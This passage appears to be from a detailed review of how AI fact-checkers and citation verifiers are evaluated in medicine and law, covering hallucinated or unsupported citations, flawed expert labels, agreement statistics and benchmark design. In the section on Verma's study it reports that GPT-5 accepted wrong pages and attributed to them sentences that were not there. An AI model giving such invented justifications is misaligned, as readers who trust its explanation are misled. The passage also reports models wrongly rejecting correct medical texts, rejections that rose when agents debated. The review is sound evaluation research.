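The developers ran it on five models with 1,200 questions, which gave over 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. The best model, GPT-4 with web search, no longer invented web addresses, but up to 30% of its statements lacked support from the sources it cited. Nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. For questions based on Reddit posts, which most resemble what patients ask, only 30% of its answers were fully supported.

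These figures measure whether the cited sources support the claims, not whether the claims are true. In one case, the model recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, an older type that sends current in one direction. The source discussed only biphasic machines, so SourceCheckup was right to reject the citation. But the advice was correct, because resuscitation guidelines recommend 360 joules for monophasic machines. In another case, the model wrote that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone, but the cited study had found that this assumption lacked support.

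To validate the program, physicians judged whether sources backed hundreds of statements. GPT-4 agreed with the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with one another. This is encouraging, but the comparison favors GPT-4 because a consensus removes some individual mistakes. Suppose three doctors and a model each judge 90% of statements correctly and make their mistakes independently. Any two of the doctors will agree with each other 82% of the time, but the equally accurate model will agree with the majority of the three 88% of the time.

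More recent systems have the same problem outside medicine. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) had a language model judge reports that four commercial research tools wrote on 100 questions. The cited source fully supported the claim in 55% to 71% of cases, depending on the tool. OpenAI's tool did best, but its reports averaged 109 claim-source pairs, so around 30 per report lacked full support.

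### True answers with the wrong source

The defibrillator advice was a true answer with the wrong source. In law this counts as a serious error in its own right, because a court needs to know which authority a rule comes from. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, therefore judged answers and sources separately. They illustrate the labels with the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

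| Answer | Case cited | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Accurate |
| Yes | *Miranda v. Arizona*, which concerns police questioning | Hallucination (true answer, wrong source) |
| Yes | None | Incomplete |
| No | Any or none | Hallucination (wrong answer) |

A checker that searched for its own evidence instead of using the cited case would accept the second answer because the claim is true, but one that used only the cited case would reject it.

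Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to three commercial research tools that search legal material before answering, and to GPT-4 without search. They publicly registered the questions beforehand so that they couldn't later pick ones that made the tools look bad. Three people labelled the answers by hand. A fourth, who hadn't seen their labels, judged a sample of 48 answers and gave the same label in 85.4% of cases.

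Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers to 65% of the questions and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on about 42% and hallucinated on 33%, partly because its longer answers contained more claims that could be wrong. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but 62% of its answers were incomplete. All three hallucinated less than GPT-4. The tools date from spring 2024 and the questions were deliberately hard, so these rates don't show how current tools perform in everyday use. LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free" citations, but this was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents.

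One of Westlaw's errors shows how a real source with the right words in it can still fail to support a conclusion. The tool wrote that in *Bragg v. Linden Research*, a 2007 case about the online game Second Life, the court recognized players' full intellectual property protection for the digital content they created or owned. A checker could go through the citation like this:

1. The case exists, and its name matches its reference.
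2. A text search for "participants' full intellectual property protection" finds those exact words in the opinion.
3. The full sentence says that Linden, the company behind the game, had *announced* that it would recognize this protection. The court was describing what the defendant had said and made no such ruling.

A program that stopped after the second step would accept the citation. To reject it, the verifier has to distinguish one side's arguments from the court's decision. Magesh and colleagues found that the research tools sometimes confused the two.

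### Programs that check legal citations

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI can find bad citations. They took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022 and planted errors in half of them, then added 300 statements by language models about what a case had decided. The errors were invented cases, mismatched names, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misstated rulings. The checker was a language model that could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. It kept a record of what it had confirmed and stopped after 30 steps.

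With GPT-5, this checker caught 84.4% of the errors, compared with 58.2% when GPT-5 had no search tools. It caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misstated rulings, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers, partly because free copies of opinions often lack the official page numbers. The result for misstated rulings may overstate the checker's ability, because only 42 of the 300 added statements were accurate, and a checker that tended to reject everything would have done well on them.

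GPT-5 also raised many false alarms, and only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained a planted error. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's own agent software, was correct for 76.1% of the passages it flagged but caught only 62.8% of the errors. Some false alarms came from gaps in the database. The test included 132 correct citations that couldn't be found in CourtListener. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 by searching elsewhere. A person without a subscription to a commercial database would also have difficulty confirming these citations.

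Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, removed the search problem by giving the verifier the text of the cited case or page. The models had only to decide whether it supported the passage that cited it. Verma made some citations wrong by substituting an unrelated case, and others by changing only the page number within the right case. These are some of the results for citations in court opinions:

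| Model | Unrelated cases caught | Wrong pages caught | Correct citations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 60.6% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| The same, with stricter instructions | 99.9% | 73.2% | 19.5% |

The models detected when a case was about something else, but often accepted a page on the right subject that didn't contain the point. In one example, a passage quoted a court as saying that statements "must be analyzed in context", but the substituted page discussed competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the page and supplied a sentence about context that did not appear there. For about two-thirds of the wrong pages that GPT-5 missed, its explanation attributed something to the page that wasn't there. A lawyer who read only the explanation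 would have had little reason to doubt the citation.

An ordinary text search, with some allowance for brackets and omissions, could have caught some of these mistakes. When a passage contained a direct quotation and GPT-5 failed to notice that the citation gave the wrong page, the quoted words were absent from that page 92% of the time. The stricter instructions told the models to look for the quoted words and judge the specific page, but they also made the models more likely to flag correct citations. A few of the pages counted as missed errors may have supported the claim. When legal analysts judged a small sample, they agreed with Verma's intended labels 84% to 88% of the time.

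### Is the source good authority?

Checking that a case exists and supports a claim does not show whether it is still good law. A checker can partly settle this by looking the case up in a commercial database. Westlaw, for example, puts a red flag on a case that is no longer good law on at least one point. CourtListener has no such information, so a checker that relies on it could miss that a later court overruled the case.

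Even a commercial database can make an outdated legal rule look current. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about the standard for judging abortion restrictions, it gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The tool cited a different case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which describes the old test and had not been overruled. *Reynolds* existed, contained the rule and carried a positive symbol in the database, but the claim was false because the rule came from *Casey*.

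The right verdict on an answer can also change after a test. Magesh and colleagues marked Ask Practical Law AI wrong for writing that the law in the Fifth Circuit can bar people under domestic-violence restraining orders from buying guns. The article it cited reported that the Fifth Circuit had struck down the federal ban on gun possession by people under these orders. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2024, so the tool's conclusion would now be right, but the cited article still wouldn't support it.

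Medicine has fewer formal markers of this kind. PubMed labels retracted papers, but an old guideline may carry no sign that a newer one has replaced it. In a small test, *Epistemic and ethical limits of large language models in evidence-based medicine* found that Gemini 2.5 Flash cited guidelines mostly from 2021 and 2022, while DeepSeek-R1 cited the most recent ones but also invented a reference. Language models can roughly rate a source's quality. In *ChatGPT Versus DeepSeek for Breast Cancer Information Retrieval*, the two models' ratings of cited sources scored between 0.60 and 0.80 for agreement with the experts' majority view, where 1 is perfect agreement. But a respected source can be out of date. An article in an excellent journal that gives the old advice on daily aspirin would fully support a claim that cites it for that advice.

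A current source can mislead too, if the answer leaves out the evidence against it. Suppose a drug does nothing for sprained knees, and researchers run 20 trials, each with a 1-in-40 chance of showing a benefit by luck. The chance that at least one trial shows a benefit is 1 − (39/40)²⁰, or about 40%. If one does, a chatbot could cite that real, recent trial, quote it accurately and conclude that the drug works. The checker would have to look for the other 19 trials to discover that the conclusion is wrong.

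## How can a checker be validated when experts also make mistakes?

Suppose 20 trials have tested a drug for sprained knees, and only one had a favourable result. An expert who finds only that trial will label the claim that the drug works as true. If a researcher scores checkers against the expert's label, a checker that makes the same mistake will be marked correct, while a checker that finds all 20 trials and rejects the claim will be marked wrong.

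Matching most of the experts' labels is therefore reassuring only if the experts were right and the matches aren't mostly luck.

### Agreement and luck

Two people who each accept most claims will often agree even if neither has read them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of claims on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same proportions of "true" and "false" verdicts but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance.

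Take again the invented test in which an expert judged 20 of 100 claims false. The checker rejected 18 claims, and the two agreed on 86. By chance, both would reject 0.20 × 0.18 = 3.6% of claims and both would accept 0.80 × 0.82 = 65.6%, so pₑ is 69.2%:

κ = (0.86 − 0.692) ÷ (1 − 0.692) ≈ 0.55

A program that accepted every claim would have a kappa of zero.

Kappa also depends on the mix of true and false claims, so it can change even when the checker is just as good at recognising each kind. Suppose the test had contained 320 true claims instead of 80, and the checker had rejected the same proportion of them. It would have agreed with the expert on 91% of claims instead of 86%, but kappa would have fallen to 0.38.

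Kappa also doesn't show who is right. Medical researchers often face this problem when they compare a new diagnostic test with an older one that makes mistakes. In an example from the US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*, a new test and an older one agree on 211 of 220 patients, but both are wrong about 7 of those 211. The guidance also points out that a new test that is much better than the old one will agree poorly with it, and that no statistical method can distinguish this from a new test that is bad.

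### What wrong labels do to a score

Wrong labels limit the score that even a perfect checker can reach. Suppose that every verdict is either true or false, that a share *e* of the labels is wrong, and that the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the experts'. A checker with a true accuracy of *a* will then have a measured accuracy of:

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

When a checker is scored against experts' true-or-false labels, its score includes claims on which the checker and the expert are both wrong. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect checker scores 90%, and a checker that is right 90% of the time scores 82% if its errors are independent of the experts' errors.

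A less accurate checker can score higher against expert labels than a more accurate one if it shares the experts' mistakes. Suppose experts mislabel 10 of 100 claims. A perfect checker would match 90 of their labels. A checker that makes the same 10 mistakes and 5 others would be right on only 85 claims but match 95 labels. This could happen if the second checker was trained on data labelled by similar experts.

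Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for wrong labels in 14 public collections of fact-checking examples, some of them from medicine and law. They first discarded about 42% of the examples because a language model judged the statements ambiguous or impossible to verify. Four language models then judged the remaining 1,749 examples. People inspected the 344 examples in which a model disagreed with the label and gave reasons that three language-model judges accepted. The label was wrong in 117 of these, the example was ambiguous in 159, and the model was wrong in only 68.

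Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous examples and compared the scores of nine other verifiers before and after. These are the results for the five that scored highest before these changes. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported statements.

| Verifier | Original labels | Rank | Corrected labels | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
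| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
| R1-Llama 70B | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |

MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, had looked better than three larger general models but now looked worse than all three. On the ambiguous examples alone, MiniCheck matched the original labels better than o1 did, scoring 30.9 against o1's 9.4.

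Correcting the labels may have favoured the larger models. Seo and colleagues found suspect labels by looking for disagreement with large language models, and models of the same kind tend to disagree with the same labels. The researchers excluded the four models used in this search from the ranking, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Nobody inspected the other 1,405 labels, so the true number of wrong labels could be higher than 117.

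### Wrong answer keys in physics

Scientific research offers a clearer test, because specialists can often recalculate a disputed answer. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to classify 308 apparent errors on six collections of physics problems. Only 19 were mistakes by the model. In 194 cases the question or its reference solution was faulty, and in 95 the grading program had rejected a correct answer. In one problem, the program gave the model no credit for a rope tension of P ÷ (3√6), although this equals the key's answer of √6P ÷ 18.

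When the physicists removed 86 flawed questions from the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. For this and three other collections, they re-examined only the questions that the model had apparently failed, so any wrong answer that matched a wrong key still counted as correct.

Experts can also be wrong about problems they wrote themselves. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations that specialists had contributed with solutions. The team at first marked several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrong, but when the specialists looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. Once they corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every such case, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

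The specialists had chosen problems whose answers nobody could easily guess. If a model and a physicist independently arrive at the same long number, both are probably right. But a fact-checker's verdict has only two or three possible values, so a checker and an expert can easily agree on the wrong one. To measure how often this happens, a researcher needs some claims whose correct verdict is known without relying on the expert.

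### Planted and natural errors

One way to get such claims is to plant the errors. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, who built DeepFact-Eval, did this with sentences from AI-written research reports. They based the changes on mistakes that AI research tools really make:

| Kind of mistake | Original sentence | Planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting sources | Credits one finding to Guo and another to Forsberg | Swaps the two names |
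| Analysing them | Puts antibiotic resistance genes at about one per 1,000 bacterial cells | Changes this to one per 300 |
| Generalising | Lists persistence among several factors linked to better listening scores | Makes persistence the main factor |

Planting an error takes little work because the researcher only has to confirm that the change made the sentence wrong. Finding a natural error means checking sentence after sentence, and Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues report that a single difficult claim can take hours to check.

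Natural errors can be harder to check. One report stated that the 2024 PILLAR trial found that 75% of US participants preferred an HIV-prevention injection to daily pills. The expert who rejected this had to find out that the trial was still running and that the cited press release didn't mention it. Another report called reinforcement learning the "most promising approach" to scheduling building projects under uncertainty. The expert found no agreement on this among recent reviews and marked the claim inconclusive.

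A checker's score on planted errors may not carry over to natural ones. The FDA warns of a similar problem, *spectrum bias*, in medical studies that make a test look better than it is by including very healthy and very ill people but leaving out the cases in between. Planted errors can be hard to catch. A change from 1,000 cells to 300, for example, is hard to notice without the source. But planted errors always have a definite answer. Another difference is that natural errors come from language models, so a checker built on a similar model may rate the same wrong statement as plausible.

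A checker's score also depends on the proportion of errors in the test. Of the 143 known-answer claims in the DeepFact test, 120 were planted errors and 23 were true, so a checker that rejected every claim would get 84% of them right. Among the test's other claims, 27% were unsupported, so the same checker would get only 27% of those right.

### Specialists tested in their own fields

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues hid claims with known answers among ordinary ones to find out how reliable expert labels are. They recruited doctoral students, each with at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author in the relevant field. Each student proposed six research questions, and AI research tools wrote reports on them. Each student then chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The students knew they had to pass a hidden test to receive full pay.

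Working without a checker, they labelled 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, although they had reported high confidence in their verdicts. That is 87 of 143, which leaves 56 mistakes. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues don't say how many of these were planted errors that the experts had accepted, but the total allows a range:

- If the experts wrongly rejected all 23 true claims, they missed 56 − 23 = 33 planted errors, or 28% of the 120.
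- If they rejected none of the true claims, they missed all 56, or 47%.

Specialists checking reports on their own questions missed between 28% and 47% of the planted errors. Lay raters may miss errors because they lack knowledge, but these experts missed them mostly because they had too much to read and too many sources to compare. When the researchers later revealed the hidden claims, the experts agreed with 99.3% of the intended answers, so the answers themselves were sound.

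The test covered 15 reports, three from each expert, which implies that only five people took part. Senior researchers might have done better, although in the team's pilot work they often paid less attention to fine details. Labels might also be more reliable if several experts discussed them, but Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues found that even a slight mismatch in speciality made people slower and less accurate. A second expert from a neighbouring field often deferred to the first.

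### Letting the checker dispute the label

Their alternative is *audit-then-score*. An expert still has the last word, but a checker can challenge the expert's label:

1. The expert labels each claim and gives a reason.
2. The checker judges the same claims. Where it disagrees with a label, it submits its own verdict and evidence.
3. The expert compares the two arguments and changes the label if the checker's is stronger.
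4. The researchers score the checker against the revised labels.

The experts went through three rounds, challenged first by SmolAgents, a general-purpose AI agent running on GPT-4.1, then by DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1, and finally by DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4% after the first round, about 86% after the second and 90.9% after the third. By the end, they had at most 13 hidden claims wrong, so they missed at most 11% of the planted errors. The three rounds together took the experts about half as long as the original labelling, because fewer claims were in dispute each time.

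Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues also tracked how individual verdicts changed. Their percentages match the result of the first round and correspond to these numbers of hidden claims:

| Expert at first | Checker | Expert after the audit | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
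| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |

When the experts and the checker disagreed, the experts usually settled on the correct verdict. They switched to the checker's verdict in 32 of the 40 cases where it was right, and kept their own in 19 of the 23 cases where they were right. Alone, the checker got 73% of the claims right and the experts 61%, but together they got 80% right.

The method misses mistakes that the expert and the checker share. In the first round, the experts corrected none of their labels on the 16 claims that both got wrong, because the checker agreed with them. A stronger checker may dispute some of these labels later, as the further rises suggest. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the checkers' evidence rather than from a second look, because no comparison group reconsidered its labels without a checker.

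### Does the method favour the checkers that take part?

Medical statisticians have studied a very similar procedure called *discrepant resolution*. Researchers compare a new test with an imperfect older one, use a third test to settle the disagreements, and then recalculate the new test's score. The FDA advises against this practice. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review of ways to assess a test without a perfect standard, reports that experts typically don't recommend it because the estimates are biased. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* cites it as an example of how bias enters such studies.

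The objection is that nobody re-examines the agreements, so revisions can only turn disagreements into agreements. The new test's score can therefore only rise or stay the same. The FDA notes that it would improve even if coin flips settled the disagreements. In the example with 220 patients, the two tests disagreed on nine. Settling those nine with a perfect third test raises the apparent agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%. But the new test was right for only 96.4% of patients, and the 99.5% is higher because it also counts the seven patients both tests got wrong.

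The published comparison of checkers on the DeepFact test gave them unequal chances to dispute labels. DeepFact-Eval had two rounds to do so, SmolAgents had one, and VeriScore, SAFE, FIRE, FactCheck-GPT and GPT-Researcher had none. If VeriScore correctly rejected a sentence that the expert and DeepFact-Eval had both accepted, it lost a point and couldn't dispute the label. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues explain that they held no further rounds because none of the other checkers beat DeepFact-Eval on the hidden claims. They acknowledge that repeated revisions could slowly fit the labels to one checker's tendencies, and they plan a fresh expert audit whenever revisions have changed more than 5% of the verdicts.

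The hidden claims address part of the objection because their correct verdicts were fixed in advance and they included claims on which the expert and the checker agreed. They roughly meet the FDA's condition for an unbiased estimate, which is that researchers must also test some of the agreed cases against a reliable standard. The rise to 90.9% is therefore a real improvement in the experts' labels, at least for planted errors, but it doesn't show how many natural errors the experts and DeepFact-Eval both missed.

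The bias is harder to dismiss in the team's tests on older collections. On the SciFact claims, which come with abstracts as evidence, DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 29 of 188 labels. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues re-examined only those 29 and raised the checker's estimated accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7%. They found that the abstract didn't support the original label in 12 cases and counted all 12 in the checker's favour, although a label can be correct even when its abstract doesn't support it. For the other 17 cases, experts compared the arguments without knowing which was the checker's. They could settle only 10, and preferred the checker in 4 of those.

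Some of the original labels look wrong. SciFact labels the claim that the gene CHEK2 is "not associated with breast cancer" as true. The abstract behind that label found no convincing link with common variants of the gene, but it reported a higher, though statistically uncertain, risk for women with one rare variant. DeepFact-Eval rejected the claim because geneticists treat CHEK2 as a breast cancer susceptibility gene. It would have scored higher by matching the label, but it would have given worse information.

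A fairer version of audit-then-score would let every checker dispute the labels before anyone compared the scores. The experts would also re-examine a random sample of undisputed labels, without knowing which checker had accepted or rejected them. This would take more work, but the sample would give an estimate of the mistakes that the experts and checkers share.

### Does every medical claim have a right verdict?

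All these methods assume that a correct verdict exists and that a careful enough expert could find it. Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decide less, communicate more*, doubt this for many medical claims. They asked five clinical experts to check claims from Reddit posts about health. For each claim, a search program gave all five the same ten abstracts of randomised trials. The experts rated each abstract's relevance, then chose one of six verdicts, from "refutes" to "supports", with options for inconclusive evidence and for no relevant abstracts.

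After two rounds of discussion and changes to the instructions, the experts judged five final claims. Joseph and colleagues considered a kappa of about 0.5 a reasonable target:

| Question | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Is the trial's treatment relevant to the claim? | 0.714 |
| Are its patients relevant? | 0.416 |
| Is its outcome relevant? | 0.200 |
| Is the abstract relevant overall? | 0.155 |
| Does the abstract support the claim? | 0.170 |
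| Do the ten abstracts together support the claim? | 0.124 |
| Does your own expertise support the claim? | −0.184 |

The experts could agree on what a trial had tested, but they hardly agreed on what it meant for the claim. In 20 of the 25 final judgments, they found no relevant abstract. Some claims can't be tested in a trial because it would be unethical or impractical. Others combine such specific circumstances that nobody is likely to run one.

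In an earlier round, experts read the same abstracts and disagreed about whether they supported the claim that prednisone reduces kidney inflammation in lupus, an autoimmune disease. One expert thought the trials supported it because patients improved on prednisone combined with another drug. Another thought they partly refuted it because kidney function seemed to get worse on prednisone alone. A third found none of the trials relevant because every group in them had received prednisone, so they couldn't show what it did. These disagreements came from interpreting the evidence differently rather than from carelessness, so a checker couldn't correct them by finding another source.

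Joseph and colleagues argue that such disagreements have several causes. People on social media often don't say exactly what they mean. One person had heard that pineapple juice helps with sinus inflammation, but didn't say how quickly it should work. Even if the claim had specified a time, one expert might call it a minor exaggeration and another a harmful falsehood. Checking the claim may also not address the person's main concern. Someone with ADHD wrote that herbs could regulate the menstrual cycle, but was really worried that their medication stopped working for part of each month. A verdict on the herbs wouldn't help with that, and might encourage a mistaken idea about the cause.

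Some researchers conclude that a medical fact-checker should work more like a doctor talking with a patient. It would ask what the person means and look for false assumptions. If no evidence existed for the original claim, it would suggest a related claim that evidence could settle, or decline to give a verdict. Where experts reasonably differ, it would explain their views instead of forcing them into one label.

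The evidence for this is thin. The final round had only five claims, all from social media posts rather than AI answers. The experts saw only the ten trial abstracts that the program had found, so they may have missed better evidence. Guidelines, drug leaflets and observational studies can settle many questions that no trial has addressed, and a reader can check the maximum dose of ibuprofen on a leaflet without a new trial.

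The low kappa also exaggerates the disagreement. All the experts independently found no relevant abstracts for three of the five claims, so they agreed on at least 60% of the claims. Because 80% of all judgments were "no relevant abstracts", two experts would match at least 64% of the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8). Even if they matched 70% of the time, kappa would be at most (0.70 − 0.64) ÷ (1 − 0.64), or 0.17. A checker that abstained on those three claims would have agreed with every expert on them. Joseph and colleagues also report that the experts often accepted one another's explanations as valid when their labels differed.

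Agreement can be much higher when the claims are clearer. The annotators who judged snippets for Iqbal and colleagues agreed much more than these clinicians did, though they agreed less about what was correct for the patient than about what was correct in general. The two studies differ too much to compare directly, but that drop fits Joseph and colleagues' argument that verdicts get less certain when they depend on someone's circumstances.

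A chatbot can learn some of those circumstances in conversation. If the woman with the sprained knee hadn't mentioned warfarin, the chatbot could have found out by asking what other medicines she was taking, but not by searching the medical literature. It would then have to tell her whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, and the advice from doctors and leaflets on that is largely consistent.

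## How often are checkers wrong about medical text?

A checker's score means little without knowing what a useless checker would get on the same test. Take a program that flags every text as false without reading it. It catches all the false texts, so its recall is 1, and its precision is simply the share of texts that are false. If that share is *p*, its false-class F1 is:

F1 = 2p ÷ (1 + p)

A program that flags every text as false scores 0.667 when half the texts are false, but only 0.24 when 13.6% are false, as with MedSNIP's snippets. GPT-5.4's score of 0.431 on those snippets is therefore well above the baseline, while a score of 0.67 on a test where half the texts are false is no better than flagging everything. Tossing a coin on such a test would score about 0.5.

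### Is there an error in this text?

*MedFact* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 2,116 Chinese medical texts, half of them correct and half with a single factual error. One text describes the symptoms of varicose veins accurately except for "intermittent cardiac arrest". The texts came from a company's unpublished medical encyclopedia, its question-and-answer pages and its user forums, so the models had probably not seen them in training.

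The researchers started with 27,116 texts. They used votes from seven language models to discard those that were too simple, too specialised or garbled, which left 6,405. Three licensed medical professionals then judged each text, marked any error and suggested a correction. The researchers next removed near-duplicates and any text that all seven models had judged correctly. Finally, language models reworded the remaining texts, and medical professionals reviewed the result.

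In the basic test, the models judged each text from their own knowledge. One model ran in two modes, bringing the total to 21 set-ups, and 16 of these had an F1 between 0.666 and 0.714. The table shows some of the set-ups. Its last three columns are calculated from the published precision and recall, which is possible because half the texts were false.

| Verifier | F1 | Missed errors | False alarms | Correct verdicts |
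|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 0.667 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.666 | 3% | 95% | 51% |
| o3 | 0.689 | 10% | 71% | 60% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6, thinking mode | 0.714 | 24% | 37% | 69% |
| XiaoYi (a medical model) | 0.713 | 24% | 38% | 69% |
| o1 | 0.671 | 37% | 25% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.520 | 62% | 8% | 65% |
| Medical professionals (average of three) | 0.752 | 26% | 22% | 76% |

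Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved almost exactly like the program that flags everything. Qwen2.5-72B was right more often despite a much lower F1, which is possible because F1 doesn't count correct texts that a checker accepts. The professionals did best, but they missed about a quarter of the errors and rejected more than a fifth of the correct texts.

In *MedHallu*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in English. They took 10,000 research questions with answers based on PubMed abstracts and had a language model write a wrong answer to each, about as long as the correct one. GPT-4o scored 0.737 at telling wrong answers from correct ones. The precision of models that flagged nearly everything implies that half the answers were wrong. If so, GPT-4o missed about 25% of the wrong answers and rejected about 29% of the correct ones. The other general models were much smaller and averaged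 0.533. Four models with extra medical training averaged 0.522, and one of them, OpenBioLLM, scored 0.484, slightly worse than a coin toss.

### Tests built from models' own failures

Both tests are harder than ordinary medical text because the researchers chose items based on models' failures. Pandit and colleagues tried to keep only wrong answers that at least one of three models had preferred to the correct answer. They called an answer "hard" if all three models had preferred it. GPT-4o scored 0.844 on the easy answers but 0.625 on the hard ones, which is lower than a checker would score by flagging every answer.

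This kind of selection can also exaggerate false alarms. Suppose Gemini rejects 30 of 100 correct texts, including every one that the other six models reject. All seven models accept the remaining 70, so the researchers discard those. Gemini then appears to reject 30 out of 30. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the seven models that He and colleagues used for selection, so its 95% rejection rate is probably a poor guide to how often it rejects ordinary correct texts. Selection is a weaker explanation for o3, which was not one of the seven but still rejected 71%. The comparison with the medical professionals also favours the professionals, since nobody chose the texts for having fooled them.

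Another problem with MedHallu is that some of its "wrong" answers are true. In one example, the question is how penicillin treats strep throat and the answer is "Penicillin kills bacteria." Pandit and colleagues count this as a hallucination because it leaves out essential details. Answers that misread the question make up 76% of the collection, and some of these could also be true but irrelevant. A verifier that checked only whether statements were true would accept such answers and would be scored as missing errors. A small Qwen model detected 54% of the incomplete answers, compared with 77% of those with invented evidence.

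### Finding the error

A checker can reject a false text for the wrong reason. For example, it might object to a correct symptom in the varicose veins text and miss the cardiac arrest. He and colleagues therefore also tested whether the models could identify the error. GPT-4o compared each model's answer with the experts' marking, and its judgments agreed closely with those of medical professionals on a sample (a kappa of 0.87).

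This test counted an error as missed if the model flagged the false text but picked out the wrong part. GPT-4o, tested as a verifier, flagged 80% of the false texts but found the actual error in only 56%, so it flagged almost a quarter of them for the wrong reason.

A program that flagged every text could score at most 0.667, even if it always picked out the real error, because it would still reject all the correct texts. Without outside evidence or debate between models, only XiaoYi, Doubao in thinking mode and o3 scored higher than that. XiaoYi did best of the three, scoring 0.686 when told to reason step by step, compared with 0.701 for the professionals. XiaoYi's developer, iFlytek, also built the test.

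XiaoYi and the professionals had similar scores, but XiaoYi missed fewer of the errors (28% versus 34%) and rejected more of the correct texts (38% versus 22%).

The models were better at detecting errors in sensational misinformation than in encyclopedia-style articles, but writing style made less difference when they had to locate the error. He et al. suggest that models partly judge whether a text is false by how it sounds, which doesn't help them identify the incorrect words. If so, a confident, professional style can mislead verifiers to some extent, as it does the raters.

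### Rejecting correct text

He and colleagues call the rejection of correct text *over-criticism*. It increased when several AI agents debated each text before giving a verdict. Without debate, DeepSeek-R1 rejected 75% of the correct texts and missed 9% of the errors. With debate, it rejected 84% and missed 4%. XiaoYi's rejections of correct text rose from 38% to 53%, while its missed errors fell from 24% to 18%. All five models tested this way showed the same trade-off. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that suspicions accumulate because an agent that proposes a new error adds something to the discussion, while one that agrees with the text seems to add nothing.

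The evidence that longer reasoning has the same effect is weaker. He and colleagues made two models reason for longer by inserting the word "Wait" when they were about to stop. F1 for detecting errors rose from 0.594 to 0.600 for one model and fell from 0.635 to 0.628 for the other. These changes are tiny, and F1 alone doesn't show whether false alarms increased.

In the same study, reasoning had mixed effects on false alarms. Telling DeepSeek-V3 to reason step by step raised its false alarm rate from 27% to 51%, but the same instruction lowered Qwen3's from 35% to 27%. Doubao raised fewer false alarms in thinking mode (37%) than in standard mode (55%). Debate increased the models' tendency to flag text as wrong much more consistently than reasoning did.

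Over-criticism also occurs in English. On an English translation of the texts, with step-by-step reasoning, Doubao's false-alarm rate rose from 43% to 58%. Gemini's fell from 94% to 83%, which is still very high.

### What evidence changes

Many of these mistakes come from gaps in the models' knowledge, so giving them the right passage can help a lot. When Pandit and colleagues gave GPT-4o the research text behind the correct answer, its F1 rose from 0.737 to 0.877. By the same calculation as before, missed errors fell from 25% to 13% and false alarms from 29% to 12%. These results are close to a best case, because a checker in real use has to find the passage itself.

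GPT-4o also gave a verdict more often when it had the passage. When it could answer "not sure", it judged 95% of the answers with the passage but only 34% without it. Its F1 on the answers it judged without the passage was 0.795.

He and colleagues had their models search the 6,405 texts from an earlier stage of the project. With three retrieved texts, DeepSeek-R1's false alarms fell from 75% to 49%, but its missed errors rose from 9% to 13%. The test texts came from that same collection, so a search could return a nearly identical text with the error corrected. The benefit was smaller when the models searched medical journals and guidelines instead. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.605 for finding the error without a search, 0.622 with the journals and guidelines, and 0.682 with the project's own texts.

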